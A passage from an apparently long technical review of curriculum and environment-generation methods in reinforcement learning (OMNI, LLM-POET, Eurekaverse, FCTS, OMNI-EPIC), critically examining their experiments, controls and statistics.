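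OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, about 68 compared with 46, even though its filter steered practice away from them. Harder tasks in Crafter often require the agent to complete easier ones several times, so an agent that learns to make tools also practises collecting several pieces of wood. The label "boring" does not fully fit such tasks, since collecting five pieces of wood is a step towards a harder task. In this game, the agent evidently learned repetitive tasks better by practising them as part of harder ones.

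The second test used BabyAI, a grid of rooms containing coloured balls, boxes, keys and doors, with some of the doors locked. The agent follows written instructions such as "go to a red ball". This time the list had 1,364 tasks, and GPT-4 judged which were worth learning. The agent learned 1 task with uniform sampling, 4 with learning progress and 8 with OMNI. The ranking is the same as in Crafter, but even with OMNI the agent learned less than 1% of the list, so choosing tasks well did little to overcome whatever else limited its learning.

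### A kitchen without a task list

The first two experiments used a finite list of tasks. In the third, GPT-4 proposed the tasks, with no limit on their number. The agent trained in a kitchen in AI2-THOR, a realistic three-dimensional simulator for household robots. For each new task, GPT-4 also wrote the success checker, the code that decides whether the agent has completed it. The agent learned no tasks with uniform sampling, 2 with learning progress and 13 with OMNI.

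The kitchen version is the closest to POET, because the supply of tasks has no fixed end and depends on what the agent has already learned. It is also harder to evaluate than the Crafter version, where the game itself determines whether the agent has collected coal. In the kitchen, a faulty checker written by GPT-4 could credit the agent with a task it had not done, or reject one it had. GPT-4 could propose new tasks in the same kitchen but could not add a new kind of place, a restriction that OMNI-EPIC later removed.

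### Who decided what was boring

Zhang and colleagues wrote the 90 boring tasks themselves, all by adding a number to another task, as in "collect 7 wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 only had to recognize this pattern, and the examples in its prompt already labelled such repeats as boring. The experiment shows that removing redundant tasks helps an agent learn, but it is weak evidence that GPT-3 can judge which tasks are interesting.

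Two controls in the OMNI paper support this reading. An oracle version of OMNI, with perfect knowledge of which tasks counted as interesting, performed almost the same as the version with a language model. This is a good result for the language model as a labeller, but it also means that the test could show almost no benefit from better judgement. The other control replaced the language model with sentence embeddings, which turn each task description into a list of numbers so that a program can measure how similar two descriptions are. On the numerical repeats, this method did as well as OMNI.

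Zhang and colleagues responded by adding less obvious kinds of redundancy. Compound tasks join existing tasks together, and synonymous tasks describe an existing task in different words. OMNI did better than the sentence embeddings on compound tasks, which is the paper's best evidence that a language model contributes something that a measure of textual similarity does not. The result for synonymous tasks is less convincing because the researchers had to change the prompt before the model handled them properly. Someone who did not know what kind of redundancy to expect would not know which prompt to write.

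Even with these additions, people had decided beforehand which tasks were redundant. GPT-3 and GPT-4 could apply this distinction, usually when given examples. The experiments did not test whether they could choose between two substantially different, learnable tasks when only one would prove useful later. That choice matters most for finding stepping stones. Zhang and colleagues argue that people often sense what will be useful long before they can say why, as when children learn skills through play, and that language models have absorbed this intuition from human writing. The history of the microwave oven is evidence against such foresight, and a model that has learned human intuitions has presumably learned their errors too.

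### The curriculum in other researchers' hands

Sullivan and colleagues built a software library of curriculum methods and repeated the Crafter experiment with it. Their versions of OMNI and the learning-progress curriculum matched the originals closely. They replaced the curriculum but kept the rest of the original training code, so the result confirms the method only in that setup.

Sullivan and colleagues then tried the simpler learnability score, *p*(1 − *p*), which Rutherford and colleagues had used to choose levels for robot navigation. On Crafter it did significantly better than learning progress. In theory it should do worse, because chance can inflate it, as with the jungle planks. Apparently that weakness mattered less in this game than the difficulty of estimating a change in success from noisy tests. They also found that combining this score with OMNI's language-model filter did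 not work well. The filter's benefit in the original experiment may therefore depend partly on the curriculum it was combined with.

Learning progress also transferred poorly to other games. On Procgen, a set of arcade-style games, it did no better than random level selection. In NetHack, a very long dungeon game, it sped up early training but led to a lower final score. In these games, the curriculum chose among starting layouts instead of goals. Sullivan and colleagues could not test OMNI there because the layouts are identified by numbers, which give a language model no basis for judging which layouts are more interesting.

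One way around this is to show the model pictures. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) had an agent explore on its own, then showed GPT-4 pairs of images from that exploration and asked which image in each pair was more interesting. They trained a small network to predict these preferences and used its output as a reward for further exploration. The reward peaked at moments such as picking up a key or opening a drawer. In two simulated settings, a dungeon and a robot arm at a desk, the agent interacted with objects more than an agent that only sought out what it could not yet predict.

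Unlike OMNI's language model, GPT-4 here had no information about what the agent could already do, so a drawer would stay interesting no matter how often the agent had opened it. Sancaktar and colleagues therefore added a second reward for uncertainty. This reward becomes stronger once the agent reaches an interesting situation, which pushes the agent to try something new there.

### Later tests of language models as judges

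OMNI used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are old models, so its results do not show how well current models would judge which tasks are worth learning. Several later studies have compared language models with people directly, on material where the researchers had not built in the answer.

Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Interest*, asked 63 people with college mathematics experience and 12 language models, including GPT-5 and o3, to rate how interesting competition problems were. They measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that a model's ratings account for, which ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When they split the human group in half, the two halves' average ratings predicted each other with an R² of 0.72, so the best models' ratings matched people's about as well as people's ratings matched each other. The study used only 18 problems,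 one of which was "What is 28 + 13?", so some of the agreement was easy to achieve.

Other results from the same study are less favourable to OMNI's approach. People's ratings of interest and difficulty were only moderately related, with an average R² of 0.47 for individual participants, while the figure for the reasoning models was 0.9 or higher. In OMNI, interestingness has to add information that learnability doesn't capture. If a model rates problems as interesting mainly because they are hard, its ratings would largely duplicate the information in the success rates.

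The models also agreed less with people when judging problems that language models had written. For these problems, the best correlation with human ratings was 0.34, too weak to distinguish from chance in a sample of that size. This matters more for the kitchen experiment, where GPT-4 wrote the tasks, than for Crafter, where people wrote them. Participants enjoyed some of the generated problems, so writing an interesting task and recognising one seem to be partly separate abilities.

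Results on games are also mixed. In *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used 121 board games, mostly variants of noughts and crosses that neither participants nor models were likely to have seen. People and models read the rules and estimated how much fun each game would be. Models that answered immediately were a poor match for people's estimates. Models that reasoned first were a better match, but more advanced reasoning models were not consistently closer to people. In the reasoning that Collins and colleagues could inspect, models discussed how challenging a game would be in at least 95% of cases, but its novelty in only about half to three-quarters.

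The form of the question can also determine the answer. *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025) asked GPT-4o and people whether an image was interesting, yes or no, and both answered yes for almost every image. Choosing a curriculum's tasks with this kind of question would filter out very little. OMNI avoids the problem by asking which tasks are interesting given what the agent can do, and SENSEI by asking for comparisons.

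Comparisons have problems too. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) tested language models that compare research ideas for novelty, and found that plausible changes to the prompt could shift their accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. A change that helped one model could push another below chance. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues' need to rewrite their prompt for synonyms was more than a minor inconvenience. Some of the disagreement between models and people is also systematic. In *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026), experts preferred research questions written by people, while model judges preferred those written by a model. This is a concern for any system that rates its own inventions.

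All of these studies measure how well a model agrees with people about what is interesting. A model could do this well and still be bad at picking tasks that help an agent learn, or the reverse. *rTaste* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model's choices are useful. It had research agents built on recent language models each propose five inexpensive experiments, predict the results and choose the best one. The predictions were better than a simple base rate, but there was no evidence that the experiment an agent chose was better than the first one it had proposed.

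## LLM-POET and Eurekaverse: terrain designed by a language model

OMNI's language model chose what an agent should practise but did not change the environment, which people had built. Two systems from 2024 use a language model to design the terrain. LLM-POET generates terrain for simulated soft robots from short written captions. Eurekaverse writes code for a four-legged robot's obstacle courses and revises it based on the training results.

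### From a caption to a grid

Enhanced POET draws its terrain with small neural networks called CPPNs. In *LLM-POET*, Aki, Ikeda and colleagues (2024) replaced these with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, because they thought the difficulty of POET's environments tended to hit a ceiling. They also switched from the bipedal walker to the simulator introduced in *Evolution Gym* (2022), where robots and ground are both made of small blocks called voxels. Voxels can be rigid or soft, and robots can also have motorized ones.

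A terrain in this simulator is a grid, so a language model can write it as text, with one character per cell. "H" stands for a rigid voxel, "S" for a soft one and a hyphen for empty space. The following grid is an invented example of what the caption "small environment with a hole and a soft step" might produce, and it is much smaller than the 100 × 20 grids that Aki and colleagues show.

```
--------------
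---------SS---
HHHHH--HHHHHHH
HHHHH--HHHHHHH
```

To teach GPT-3.5 this format, the researchers fine-tuned it on terrains they had drawn by hand and captioned with their shape, rough difficulty and size. The fine-tuned model still sometimes produced grids of the wrong size or used symbols that match no voxel, so a program cleaned up its output.

LLM-POET mutates a terrain in one of two ways, with equal probability. It either resubmits the old caption, which gives a different terrain because the model's output is partly random, or has a language model rewrite the caption, guided by a few example rewrites, and generates a terrain from the new version.

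The fine-tuned model also generated recognizable terrains for "pyramid" and "spiky", words that appeared in none of the fine-tuning captions. The spiky terrain had vertical columns of blocks, which none of the hand-drawn terrains contained. This is evidence of generator skill, since the model was not simply copying its examples. But GPT-3.5's original training data presumably contained both words many times, so the model was connecting familiar words to an unfamiliar format. Aki and colleagues show one picture for each word and do not report how often such captions work.

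### Training on the terrains

LLM-POET starts with ten pairs of terrains and agents. On each of 100 passes, it trains every agent on its own terrain with 30 steps of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that served as a control for Enhanced POET. It then transfers agents between terrains much as POET does, scoring each agent by the distance it travels. Finally, it randomly picks a high-scoring terrain and derives a new one from it.

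The steps that Aki and colleagues list include neither a minimal criterion nor a novelty ranking, the two filters that Enhanced POET used to choose among new terrains. How well the agents cross the terrains affects which ones have offspring, but the language model never receives those results.

### What the 34% measures

LLM-POET and Enhanced POET produce different terrains, so their agents' average scores cannot be compared directly. Aki and colleagues instead compared each system with PPO alone. For every terrain, they trained an agent from scratch five times and subtracted the best of those five scores from the full system's best score on that terrain. The average gain was 1.11 ± 0.42 over LLM-POET's 97 terrains, and 0.83 ± 0.42 over 95 terrains from a version that used CPPNs.

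The paper's headline result, a 34% increase "in the performance gain of co-evolution", comes from dividing 1.11 by 0.83. (The conclusion gives 34.4%, which is possible given the rounding.) The 34% is the increase in the advantage over PPO, not in the distance the agents travelled. Both versions add one terrain per pass, so the similar number of terrains is not evidence about diversity.

Whether the difference of 0.28 could be due to chance depends on what "±" means, which the paper does not say. It could be the standard deviation, which describes how much the gain varies from terrain to terrain, the standard error, which describes the uncertainty in the average, or the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, which is about twice the standard error. If 0.42 is a standard deviation, dividing it by the square root of the number of terrains gives a standard error of about 0.043. The standard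 error of the difference is then √(0.043² + 0.043²), or about 0.06. The table treats the terrains as independent.

| Meaning of ± 0.42 | Standard error of the difference | Difference in standard errors | Chance of a gap this large if there were no true difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation across terrains | 0.06 | 4.6 | Less than 1 in 100,000 |
| Half-width of a 95% interval | 0.30 | 0.9 | About 36% |
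| Standard error of each average | 0.59 | 0.5 | About 64% |

The 0.42 is most likely a standard deviation. If it were the standard error, the gains would have a standard deviation of about 4.1, nearly four times their average, and POET would have to do worse than plain PPO on many of its own terrains. Aki and colleagues say their result has high uncertainty, perhaps because the ranges 1.11 ± 0.42 and 0.83 ± 0.42 overlap. But ranges based on standard deviations can overlap heavily even when the averages clearly differ.

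### One run or ninety-seven terrains?

Even on that reading, the calculation is too generous, because the terrains in a run are not independent. Most descend from earlier ones, and the agents move between them. If one agent discovers a good gait early, it can raise the score on dozens of terrains. The comparison should therefore be between whole runs, but Aki and colleagues do not say how many they made. Their description suggests one for each condition.

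Even modest variation between runs could make the difference statistically insignificant. If repeating a run typically changed its average gain by 0.1, less than a quarter of the variation between terrains, the standard error of the difference would rise from 0.06 to about 0.15. The gap would then be 1.8 standard errors instead of 4.6, just short of the usual threshold for significance. One run per method is not enough to estimate how large this variation is.

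Results can vary widely between runs when robots learn to walk. In *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026) trained five simulated four-legged robots with 14 terrain curricula, repeated each combination five times, and treated each run as one observation in their statistical tests. On the Unitree Go1, a curriculum that picks levels by learnability averaged 45% success on random terrain, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between runs. Another robot never learned to walk in some runs.

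It is also unclear whether the coevolved agents trained for longer than the controls. An agent in LLM-POET can have trained for up to 3,000 PPO steps, including its ancestors' training, and the score on a terrain is the best among all the agents transferred there. The control is the best of five PPO runs, but the paper does not give their length. If those runs were shorter, part of the apparent gain from coevolution comes from extra training. This would affect both versions, but probably not equally, because extra training matters more on harder terrain.

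### Diversity or difficulty

Aki and colleagues interpret the larger gain as a sign that the language model's terrains were more diverse, so agents picked up more skills by moving between them. They reason that the two versions differed only in how they generated terrain. The generator is therefore the likely cause of any real difference, but we can't tell from this which property of the terrain was responsible.

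Terrain difficulty could produce the same result. The gain is close to zero on flat ground, where PPO alone does nearly as well as POET, and on impassable ground, where both fail. It is largest on terrain where PPO gets stuck but an agent with previous experience does not. A generator that produced a hundred nearly identical terrains of this kind would score very well on the measure. GPT-3.5 had also learned from terrains that people drew, some of them presumably meant to be hard, while the CPPNs had no such examples.

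Li and colleagues write that researchers still have few established ways to measure some properties of generated environments, including diversity and complexity. Testing agents on terrain that neither version had generated would avoid much of this problem, since more skilled agents should do better there whatever they trained on. Gilewicz and colleagues ran this kind of test with five robots, using types of terrain that no curriculum had included. On three of the robots, the curriculum that did best on random levels did not do best on the new terrain. On the Go1, a curriculum of only easy terrain and one that adjusted difficulty to the robot's success were nearly tied on random levels, at 61.6% and 62.3%, but scored 38.6% and 45.8% on the new terrain.

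### Eurekaverse: revising the course after training

Eurekaverse, from the University of Pennsylvania, trains a Unitree Go1, a robot about the size of a small dog, on parkour courses where it climbs boxes, jumps gaps and crosses ramps. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o write each course as a Python function. The function returns a grid of ground heights for a 12 by 4 metre area, along with eight goals that the robot must reach in order. It takes a difficulty setting between 0 and 1, so one function describes a family of courses, with wider gaps at higher settings.

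GPT-4o gets a description of the task and one example function. Somewhat more than half of the functions it writes pass an automatic check, which rejects code that fails to run and terrain that is obviously too high. Typical errors include heights in the wrong units.

A full run has five rounds, and each round has four stages.

1. Eight copies of the robot's policy train separately for 2,000 steps, each on its own set of ten course functions. A robot moves up a difficulty level if it reaches 80% of the goals and down if it reaches fewer than 40%.
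2. The program tests all eight policies on every course generated so far, including those that the other policies trained on.
3. The best policy becomes the starting point for about three-quarters of the next round's copies, and the second-best for the rest.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the courses that the selected policies trained on. It sees the old code, the share of goals reached, the parts of the reward, how often the feet came too close to an edge, and descriptions of earlier courses. If the robot reached more than 80% of the goals, the prompt asks for a harder course. Below 20% it asks for an easier one, and in between for a different course of the same difficulty.

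This takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors and costs about $15 in fees for GPT-4o.

In Eurekaverse, unlike in LLM-POET, the language model receives the agent's results before designing the next course. But the search is less open-ended, because it has a fixed aim, parkour, and each round builds almost entirely on the previous one instead of on an archive of diverging branches. An earlier version also reused old courses, chosen by learning progress. Liang and colleagues dropped this feature when they found that a better-tuned progression of difficulty made it unnecessary.

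### Against courses that people designed

Liang and colleagues built a benchmark of 20 obstacle types, each at ten levels of difficulty, and kept it hidden from GPT-4o. They mainly compared Eurekaverse with a policy trained on hand-designed courses from *Extreme Parkour*, an earlier project. That policy learned faster at first but levelled off, while the Eurekaverse policy kept improving and eventually reached nearly two more goals per course, averaged over three full runs. The Eurekaverse policy's final result was close to that of a policy trained directly on the benchmark.

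Liang and colleagues point out that the comparison doesn't count the time people spent designing the older courses. However, Eurekaverse trains for 80,000 steps in total, of which only 10,000 belong to the final policy's own line of descent, and it picks from eight candidates after every round. The paper describes no similar selection for the hand-designed courses, so part of Eurekaverse's advantage may come from having more attempts.

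The controls within Eurekaverse give better evidence about the effect of feedback. In one, GPT-4o received no training results and always had to make the courses harder. The policy improved at about the normal rate for the first few rounds, then got worse as the courses became too hard for it. This shows that difficulty has to follow the robot's ability, but not that GPT-4o made good use of the detailed statistics, because a simple instruction to make the course harder, easier or different might have been enough.

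In another Eurekaverse control, GPT-4o wrote a fixed set of courses, making each different from those before it. A policy trained on this set did worse than one trained with full Eurekaverse, so variety alone was not enough in this setting, which bears on LLM-POET's claim about diversity. Starting training on the final round's courses also gave poor results, much as direct training on POET's late courses had.

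In *Towards Adaptive Environment Generation for Training Embodied Agents*, Yeo, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that diversity without feedback is inefficient, though they had not yet trained an agent on the rooms they generated. They also found that language models can misjudge the spatial effect of a change, such as whether moving a sofa narrows a passage. To address this, they showed the model a picture of the result, whereas Eurekaverse uses only text feedback.

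### Trials on a real robot

To move to a physical Go1, Liang and colleagues trained a second policy to imitate the first using images from a depth camera. They compared it with a policy trained on the hand-designed courses. The tests used boxes, gaps and ramps, with ten trials at each difficulty, and a staircase, with ten trials in total. Eurekaverse's policy generally did better. With it, the robot jumped gaps of up to 75 cm, longer than its body, and climbed boxes more than 50 cm high, above its standing height of 40 cm. The ramp comparison is incomplete because the researchers stopped the other policy's trials after it damaged the robot.

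The robot also completed four combined courses the team designed after training, one of which included a yoga ball. These were demonstrations, with no success rates or comparison. The project's website, *Eurekaverse* (2024), also shows some failures and reports a "noticeable gap" between behaviour in simulation and in reality.

Some of these learned skills look impressive. When the robot misjudged a jump, for example, it kicked up its hind legs so that its front feet could find a better hold. Liang and colleagues suggest that it learned to recover because training continued after a slip and because they added noise to the camera images. Both are features of the training setup, so the recovery does not show that the language model's courses were responsible.

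### A second test, on scanned sites

In *FCTS*, published two years later, another team (Parameswaran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested Eurekaverse on much less regular ground. They ran its procedure with a far newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tested the resulting policy in simulated copies of two real sites, one covered in debris and one with exposed beams. They compared Eurekaverse with the same hand-designed courses and with their own method, failure-guided curriculum tree search (FCTS). The table gives the share of attempts that reached the end of the route.

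| Routes | Hand-designed courses | Eurekaverse | FCTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debris, easy | 29.8% | 29.4% | 84.0% |
| Debris, medium | 23.9% | 28.4% | 85.8% |
| Debris, hard | 11.8% | 0.8% | 44.7% |
| Debris, very hard | 0.6% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
| Beams, medium | 0.0% | 25.0% | 10.2% |
| Beams, hard | 10.9% | 19.1% | 27.7% |

Eurekaverse kept its advantage over the hand-designed courses on the beams but lost most of it on the debris. On three other debris routes, neither approach succeeded more than about 5% of the time. These results come from a rival team's re-run and could change with another training run, but a much stronger language model did not guarantee better courses.

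FCTS gives the language model more specific feedback. It runs each policy 512 times on a set of test terrains and finds the point where the robot most often stops. The model receives that location, the cause of the failure, the robot's orientation, a height map of the surroundings and pictures. The model writes one terrain that reproduces the problem, one that varies it and one that combines the two.

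FCTS also brings back branching. It keeps earlier policies in a tree and can return to any of them. It judges a new policy by training temporary descendants for two more rounds and measuring their performance, because a terrain that enables later progress may bring no immediate gain. Searching for stepping stones this way takes more compute, but it doesn't rely on anyone's intuition about which ones will be useful.

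The large gains on debris therefore cannot be credited to the feedback alone. Parameswaran and colleagues changed the feedback and the search together, and for each site they also picked the FCTS policy that did best on that site's terrain. They do not describe doing this for the other methods.

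## OMNI-EPIC: whole environments written as code

In Eurekaverse, a language model designed the terrain, but people chose the robot's task and reward in advance. In OMNI-EPIC, which Faldor and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, language models generate those too. They propose a task in words, then write a program containing the simulated world, the reward, the rules for ending an attempt and a test of success. An agent trains on the task, and the outcome goes into an archive that later proposals draw on.

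The main experiments use a simulated robot called R2D2 in PyBullet, a physics simulator. The robot has six actions: do nothing, go forward, go backward, turn left, turn right and jump. It receives its joint positions and speeds, along with a 64 × 64 pixel image.

### From two bridges to a third

The researchers started the archive with three tasks: crossing a bridge with 2-metre gaps, climbing stairs and kicking a ball into a goal. In one run, the first task the system added was a bridge without gaps whose five segments rise and fall. Once agents had learned to cross both bridges, the system generated a third that combined gaps with moving segments.

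The program first picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the five learned tasks and five failed tasks most similar to it. It measures similarity by comparing embeddings of the tasks' descriptions and code. Faldor and colleagues chose similar tasks over varied ones so that the model could use them as stepping stones.

Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model from Anthropic, is then prompted to describe a new task that is novel, useful or surprising and that the robot could learn next, given its successes and failures. For the third bridge, the model specified six segments separated by 1-metre gaps, half as wide as those in the original bridge.

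The same model turns the description into Python, using five worked examples as a guide. In the bridge's code, one function places the robot on the start platform and another moves the segments at each time step. The robot gets 1 point for every step it stays up on the bridge or a platform and loses 1 otherwise, and it gets an additional reward that increases with its speed toward the far side. The attempt ends if the robot falls. If the program produces an error, the model receives the error message and rewrites the code, within the five-try limit.

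Next, OpenAI's GPT-4o compares the task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. This extends the model of interestingness that Zhang and colleagues introduced in OMNI. OMNI-EPIC uses the idea both in the proposal prompt and here, because the proposal prompt has room for only a small part of a large archive. Another reason is that Faldor and colleagues think models are often better at evaluating a solution than at producing one.

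If the task passes, an agent trains on it for 2 million steps with DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Each task gets its own agent, as in POET, and the agent starts from the policy for the most similar task already learned. The agent for the third bridge started from the policy for the bridge with moving segments. That policy must have started from the policy for one of the three original tasks, most likely the bridge with gaps, so the final agent had probably practised on gaps and then on moving segments.

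Finally, a success checker decides whether the agent has done the task. The agent passed this check on the third bridge. If the agent fails, GPT-4o can revise the environment, for instance by changing the reward or simplifying the world, and the agent tries again. The experiments allowed one revision. If the agent still fails, the task enters the archive as a failure and can appear in later prompts as an example of a task that was too difficult.

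### Keeping the success check apart from the reward

A reward has to guide an agent that cannot yet do the task, so it gives credit for partial progress, which makes it a poor test of success. On the bridges, for example, a robot that never leaves the start platform still earns a point at every step. A separate function, the success checker, tests only whether the robot has reached the far platform. Training never uses this result as a reward, so the agent does not learn to exploit mistakes in the checker.

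This protection is limited because the same model writes both functions from the same description, so one misunderstanding can affect both. Tasks with lenient checks are also more likely to enter the archive as learned, because an agent can more easily pass those checks by accident.

Faldor and colleagues published the code for most of the tasks in one training run, and several of the checks do not match the descriptions.

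| Task as described | What the check requires |
|---|---|
| Avoid flying balls for 60 seconds | Avoid them for 16 seconds |
| Push a cube into a target zone | The robot itself is in the zone |
| Push a box to a wall, climb onto it and jump on top of the wall | The robot touches the wall |
| Cross a moving bridge to a platform 3 metres wide | The robot is within 25 cm of the platform's centre |

The first three checks are too lenient. The last is too strict because the code uses the platform's thickness instead of its length. The mistake with the cube is easy to overlook, since the function that should measure from the cube to the zone always measures from the robot. The code for an almost identical earlier task measures this distance correctly.

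With the faulty version, a robot could pass by driving into an empty zone. The archive would then list cube-pushing as learned, and the model might propose harder versions of the task. The agents trained on those versions might start from a policy that had never pushed a cube.

Mistakes elsewhere in the code can make a task harder than intended. In one version of a task where the robot must kick a ball into a moving goal, the attempt ends when the ball goes out of bounds. The code puts the boundary along the line from the robot to the middle of the goal's path, so half the field is out of bounds and the attempt ends if the ball drifts even slightly to that side.

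Faldor and colleagues tested how often the checks were right by showing 50 people videos of the robot along with the task descriptions. The participants' judgements of whether the robot had succeeded matched the checker's 72.7% of the time.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the videos showed successes. In the training run the paper details, agents passed 16 of 22 tasks, which is also 72.7%. Someone who answered "yes" to every video from that run would have matched the checker just as often. Two judges who each answered "yes" 73% of the time without watching the videos would agree about 60% of the time. The paper does not give the agreement expected by chance. It also does not separate wrongly failed tasks, which waste some training, from wrongly passed ones, which become false stepping stones.

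The researchers also tried having a model that can interpret images do the checking. It received one snapshot of the robot per second of the attempt, plus the description and code. It was not accurate enough in preliminary tests, but they expected later models to do better.

### Two hundred tasks with no agent

Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues also ran the generator for 200 iterations without any agents. They assumed that agents would learn every task and added each one to the archive unless its code would not run.

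The tasks varied. Some involved kicking balls past moving obstacles, others delivering objects to a target, and others crossing moving platforms or rough ground. The robot also had to set and clear tables in a busy restaurant, search a two-storey building for a person, and dodge balls fired from five launchers. Settings differed within each group. One retrieval task took place outdoors, another in connected rooms, and a third on two levels joined by a ramp.

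The researchers point out that many of the generated tasks have moving platforms, buttons or levers, while none of the three original tasks do. But the model was also given worked examples of environment code, including a boat that carries the robot across lava when the robot presses a button, and a door that opens with a lever. So these ideas were available from the start, though the restaurant and the search and rescue were not among the examples.

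Because the program assumed success, this run is not evidence that the tasks were learnable, and some clearly required skills the robot lacked. According to the published prompt, R2D2 can push objects but cannot grab, carry or stack them, and the model should not suggest tasks that require those skills. Yet at least 4 of the 14 tasks that the paper describes in full require lifting or carrying. In the restaurant task, for example, the robot must stack clean dishes and load dirty ones into a bin. With real training, failures on such tasks would have entered the archive and might have led the model to propose fewer of them.

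Code that runs can also differ greatly from the task it is supposed to represent. In one description, the robot must clean up a construction site by picking up bricks, metal and wood one piece at a time and placing them in the correct bins while avoiding a bulldozer and an excavator. In the code, the bins are solid blocks, so nothing can go inside them. A piece counts as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed once it touches the right block. The excavator is a sphere that moves in a circle.

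This program may still define a usable task, pushing objects of different shapes to different places, but the task is much simpler than the description suggests. Anyone who judges the run's creativity by its descriptions will overestimate what the model built. The success check also depends on a record of placed objects that the reward function updates, so reward and success are not fully separate here.

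### Five runs with training

Each task, including training, took about an hour on two graphics processors. Faldor and colleagues did five short runs from the same three starting tasks. In the run they show in detail, agents learned 16 of the 22 tasks they attempted, and GPT-4o rejected one other task as uninteresting. That success rate of about 73% is above the median of 63.2% for all five runs, so this run appears to be one of the better ones.

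The single rejection suggests that the second interestingness check had little effect in this run. A task passes this check if it meets any one of five criteria in the prompt, including being fun to watch. The archive was also small enough that the first prompt could cover much of it, so the second check should matter more in longer runs.

Some later tasks appear to respond to agents' failures. After an agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge, the next three tasks about crossing platforms involved no pushing. In another case, an agent failed on a course scattered with rocks and trees, and the model wrote an easier version.

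The paper attributes the easier course to having fewer obstacles. In the code, the number only fell from ten to nine, but the obstacles now stood in a regular grid with 3.5 metres of clear space between neighbours across the course, and hitting one no longer ended the attempt. These two changes made a bigger difference. The revision was sensible, and it changed the rules, which POET could not do, as well as the layout.

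The researchers tested this use of past results by removing parts of the system. They present one run of each variant.

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system (the run shown in detail) | 16 |
| Archive examples picked at random instead of by similarity | 5 |
| No failed tasks in the prompt | 7 |
| No request for learnable tasks | 0 |

Without examples of failed tasks, the model proposed tasks similar to ones that agents had already failed, which is direct evidence that the record of failures was useful. The numbers are less reliable because they compare single runs with one of the better runs of the full system.

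The last variant's prompt no longer asks for learnable tasks, but it also adds an instruction to design rich environments with many different objects and terrains. This added complexity may have caused some of the failures. The result still shows that the model could easily write tasks beyond the agent's ability.

### Without the archive or the interest in novelty

Two further controls tested the system's main components over repeated runs. One had no archive, and the other kept the archive but dropped the request for interesting tasks from the prompt and skipped the later step in which GPT-4o judged whether a task was interesting.

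Faldor and colleagues compared the variety of the tasks by cell coverage. They reduced the tasks' embeddings to two dimensions, divided the resulting map into a 50 × 50 grid, and counted the cells that contained at least one task. In long runs without agents, the full system covered more cells than either control.

The paper reports that this difference was statistically significant (p < 0.05) on a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two groups of results. Each method had only three runs. There are 20 ways to divide six ranked runs into two groups of three, so even if every run of the full system beat every run of a control, the exact p-value would be 1/20, or 0.05, on a one-sided test and 0.10 on a two-sided test. The reported value presumably comes from an approximation or from pooling the controls. A consistent lead over three runs is still some evidence, but weaker than the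 reported p-value suggests. In the shorter runs with agents, some of the differences were not significant.

It is also unsurprising that both ingredients increased variety. The researchers set the model's temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness in its output. Without an archive, the model presumably received nearly the same prompt each time, so it was likely to repeat itself. The other control shows that a model produces more varied tasks when prompted for novelty. These results confirm that the parts work as intended, but cell coverage does not measure whether the extra variety was useful to an agent. The researchers also removed both forms of the interestingness request together, so it is impossible to tell how much GPT-4o's later verdict contributed.

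The second measure, ANNECS-OMNI, measures progress in runs that include training. ANNECS, which comes from POET, counts new environments that are suitably difficult and eventually solved. ANNECS-OMNI also requires a language model to judge each task interesting compared with those already solved. The full system scored significantly higher than both controls, and its count kept rising until the runs ended. Five runs per method are enough for an exact test to support the claim of significance.

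For the full system, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI gave identical counts, because every learned task also qualified as interesting. This was likely, since each task had already passed a similar test before training. The full system's lead on ordinary ANNECS is better evidence, because that count gives no credit for passing a similar test again. Both counts still depend on the generated success checkers, which may pass an agent by mistake.

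Faldor and colleagues call the steady rise a "new high watermark" for open-ended algorithms. But each run contained only about two dozen tasks, too few to show whether progress would eventually stop. The original POET kept pace with its successor for a long time before levelling off.

### Could agents have learned the tasks directly?

POET's researchers trained new walkers on courses that POET had solved, and the walkers failed on the hardest ones. In the closest equivalent for OMNI-EPIC, Faldor and colleagues took the tasks from the five runs and trained a new agent from scratch on each, with the same 2 million steps per task as the original agents. The median share of tasks learned was 36.8%, compared with 63.2% for agents that started from an earlier policy. The 95% confidence intervals, 31.6–53.7% and 42.1–69.5%, overlap.

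Starting from an earlier policy therefore seems to help, but a substantial share of the tasks did not require it. A new agent did not learn the others within 2 million steps, but this does not rule out learning them through direct training.

The budgets were also less equal than they look, because an agent that inherits a policy benefits from all the training that went into it. If the third bridge's policy came from the bridge with gaps via the moving bridge, it had about 6 million steps of training, three times as many as its control. Enhanced POET gave its controls enough steps to cover training on the target's ancestors as well. A similar test here would give the new agents more training steps and perhaps a simple sequence of wider and wider gaps to train on.

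This comparison is fairer than POET's in one respect, because it includes tasks that the full system failed to learn, so the original agents were not guaranteed a 100% success rate. They still had a less obvious advantage, because the model chose each task based on what agents with inherited policies had learned.

As the runs went on, the share of tasks learned fell, and the gap between the two groups widened. Faldor and colleagues take both trends as evidence that the tasks were getting harder. The falling success rate supports that interpretation, but the gap could also have widened because the inherited policies had accumulated more training.

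The results do not include a separate from-scratch score for the third bridge. The agent crossed it after learning a related bridge, but whether it needed either of the earlier ones is unknown. The third bridge is a good example of the model combining two old tasks into a new one, but it is much weaker evidence than POET's late courses that the combination made an otherwise unreachable skill possible.

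### One robot and one agent per task

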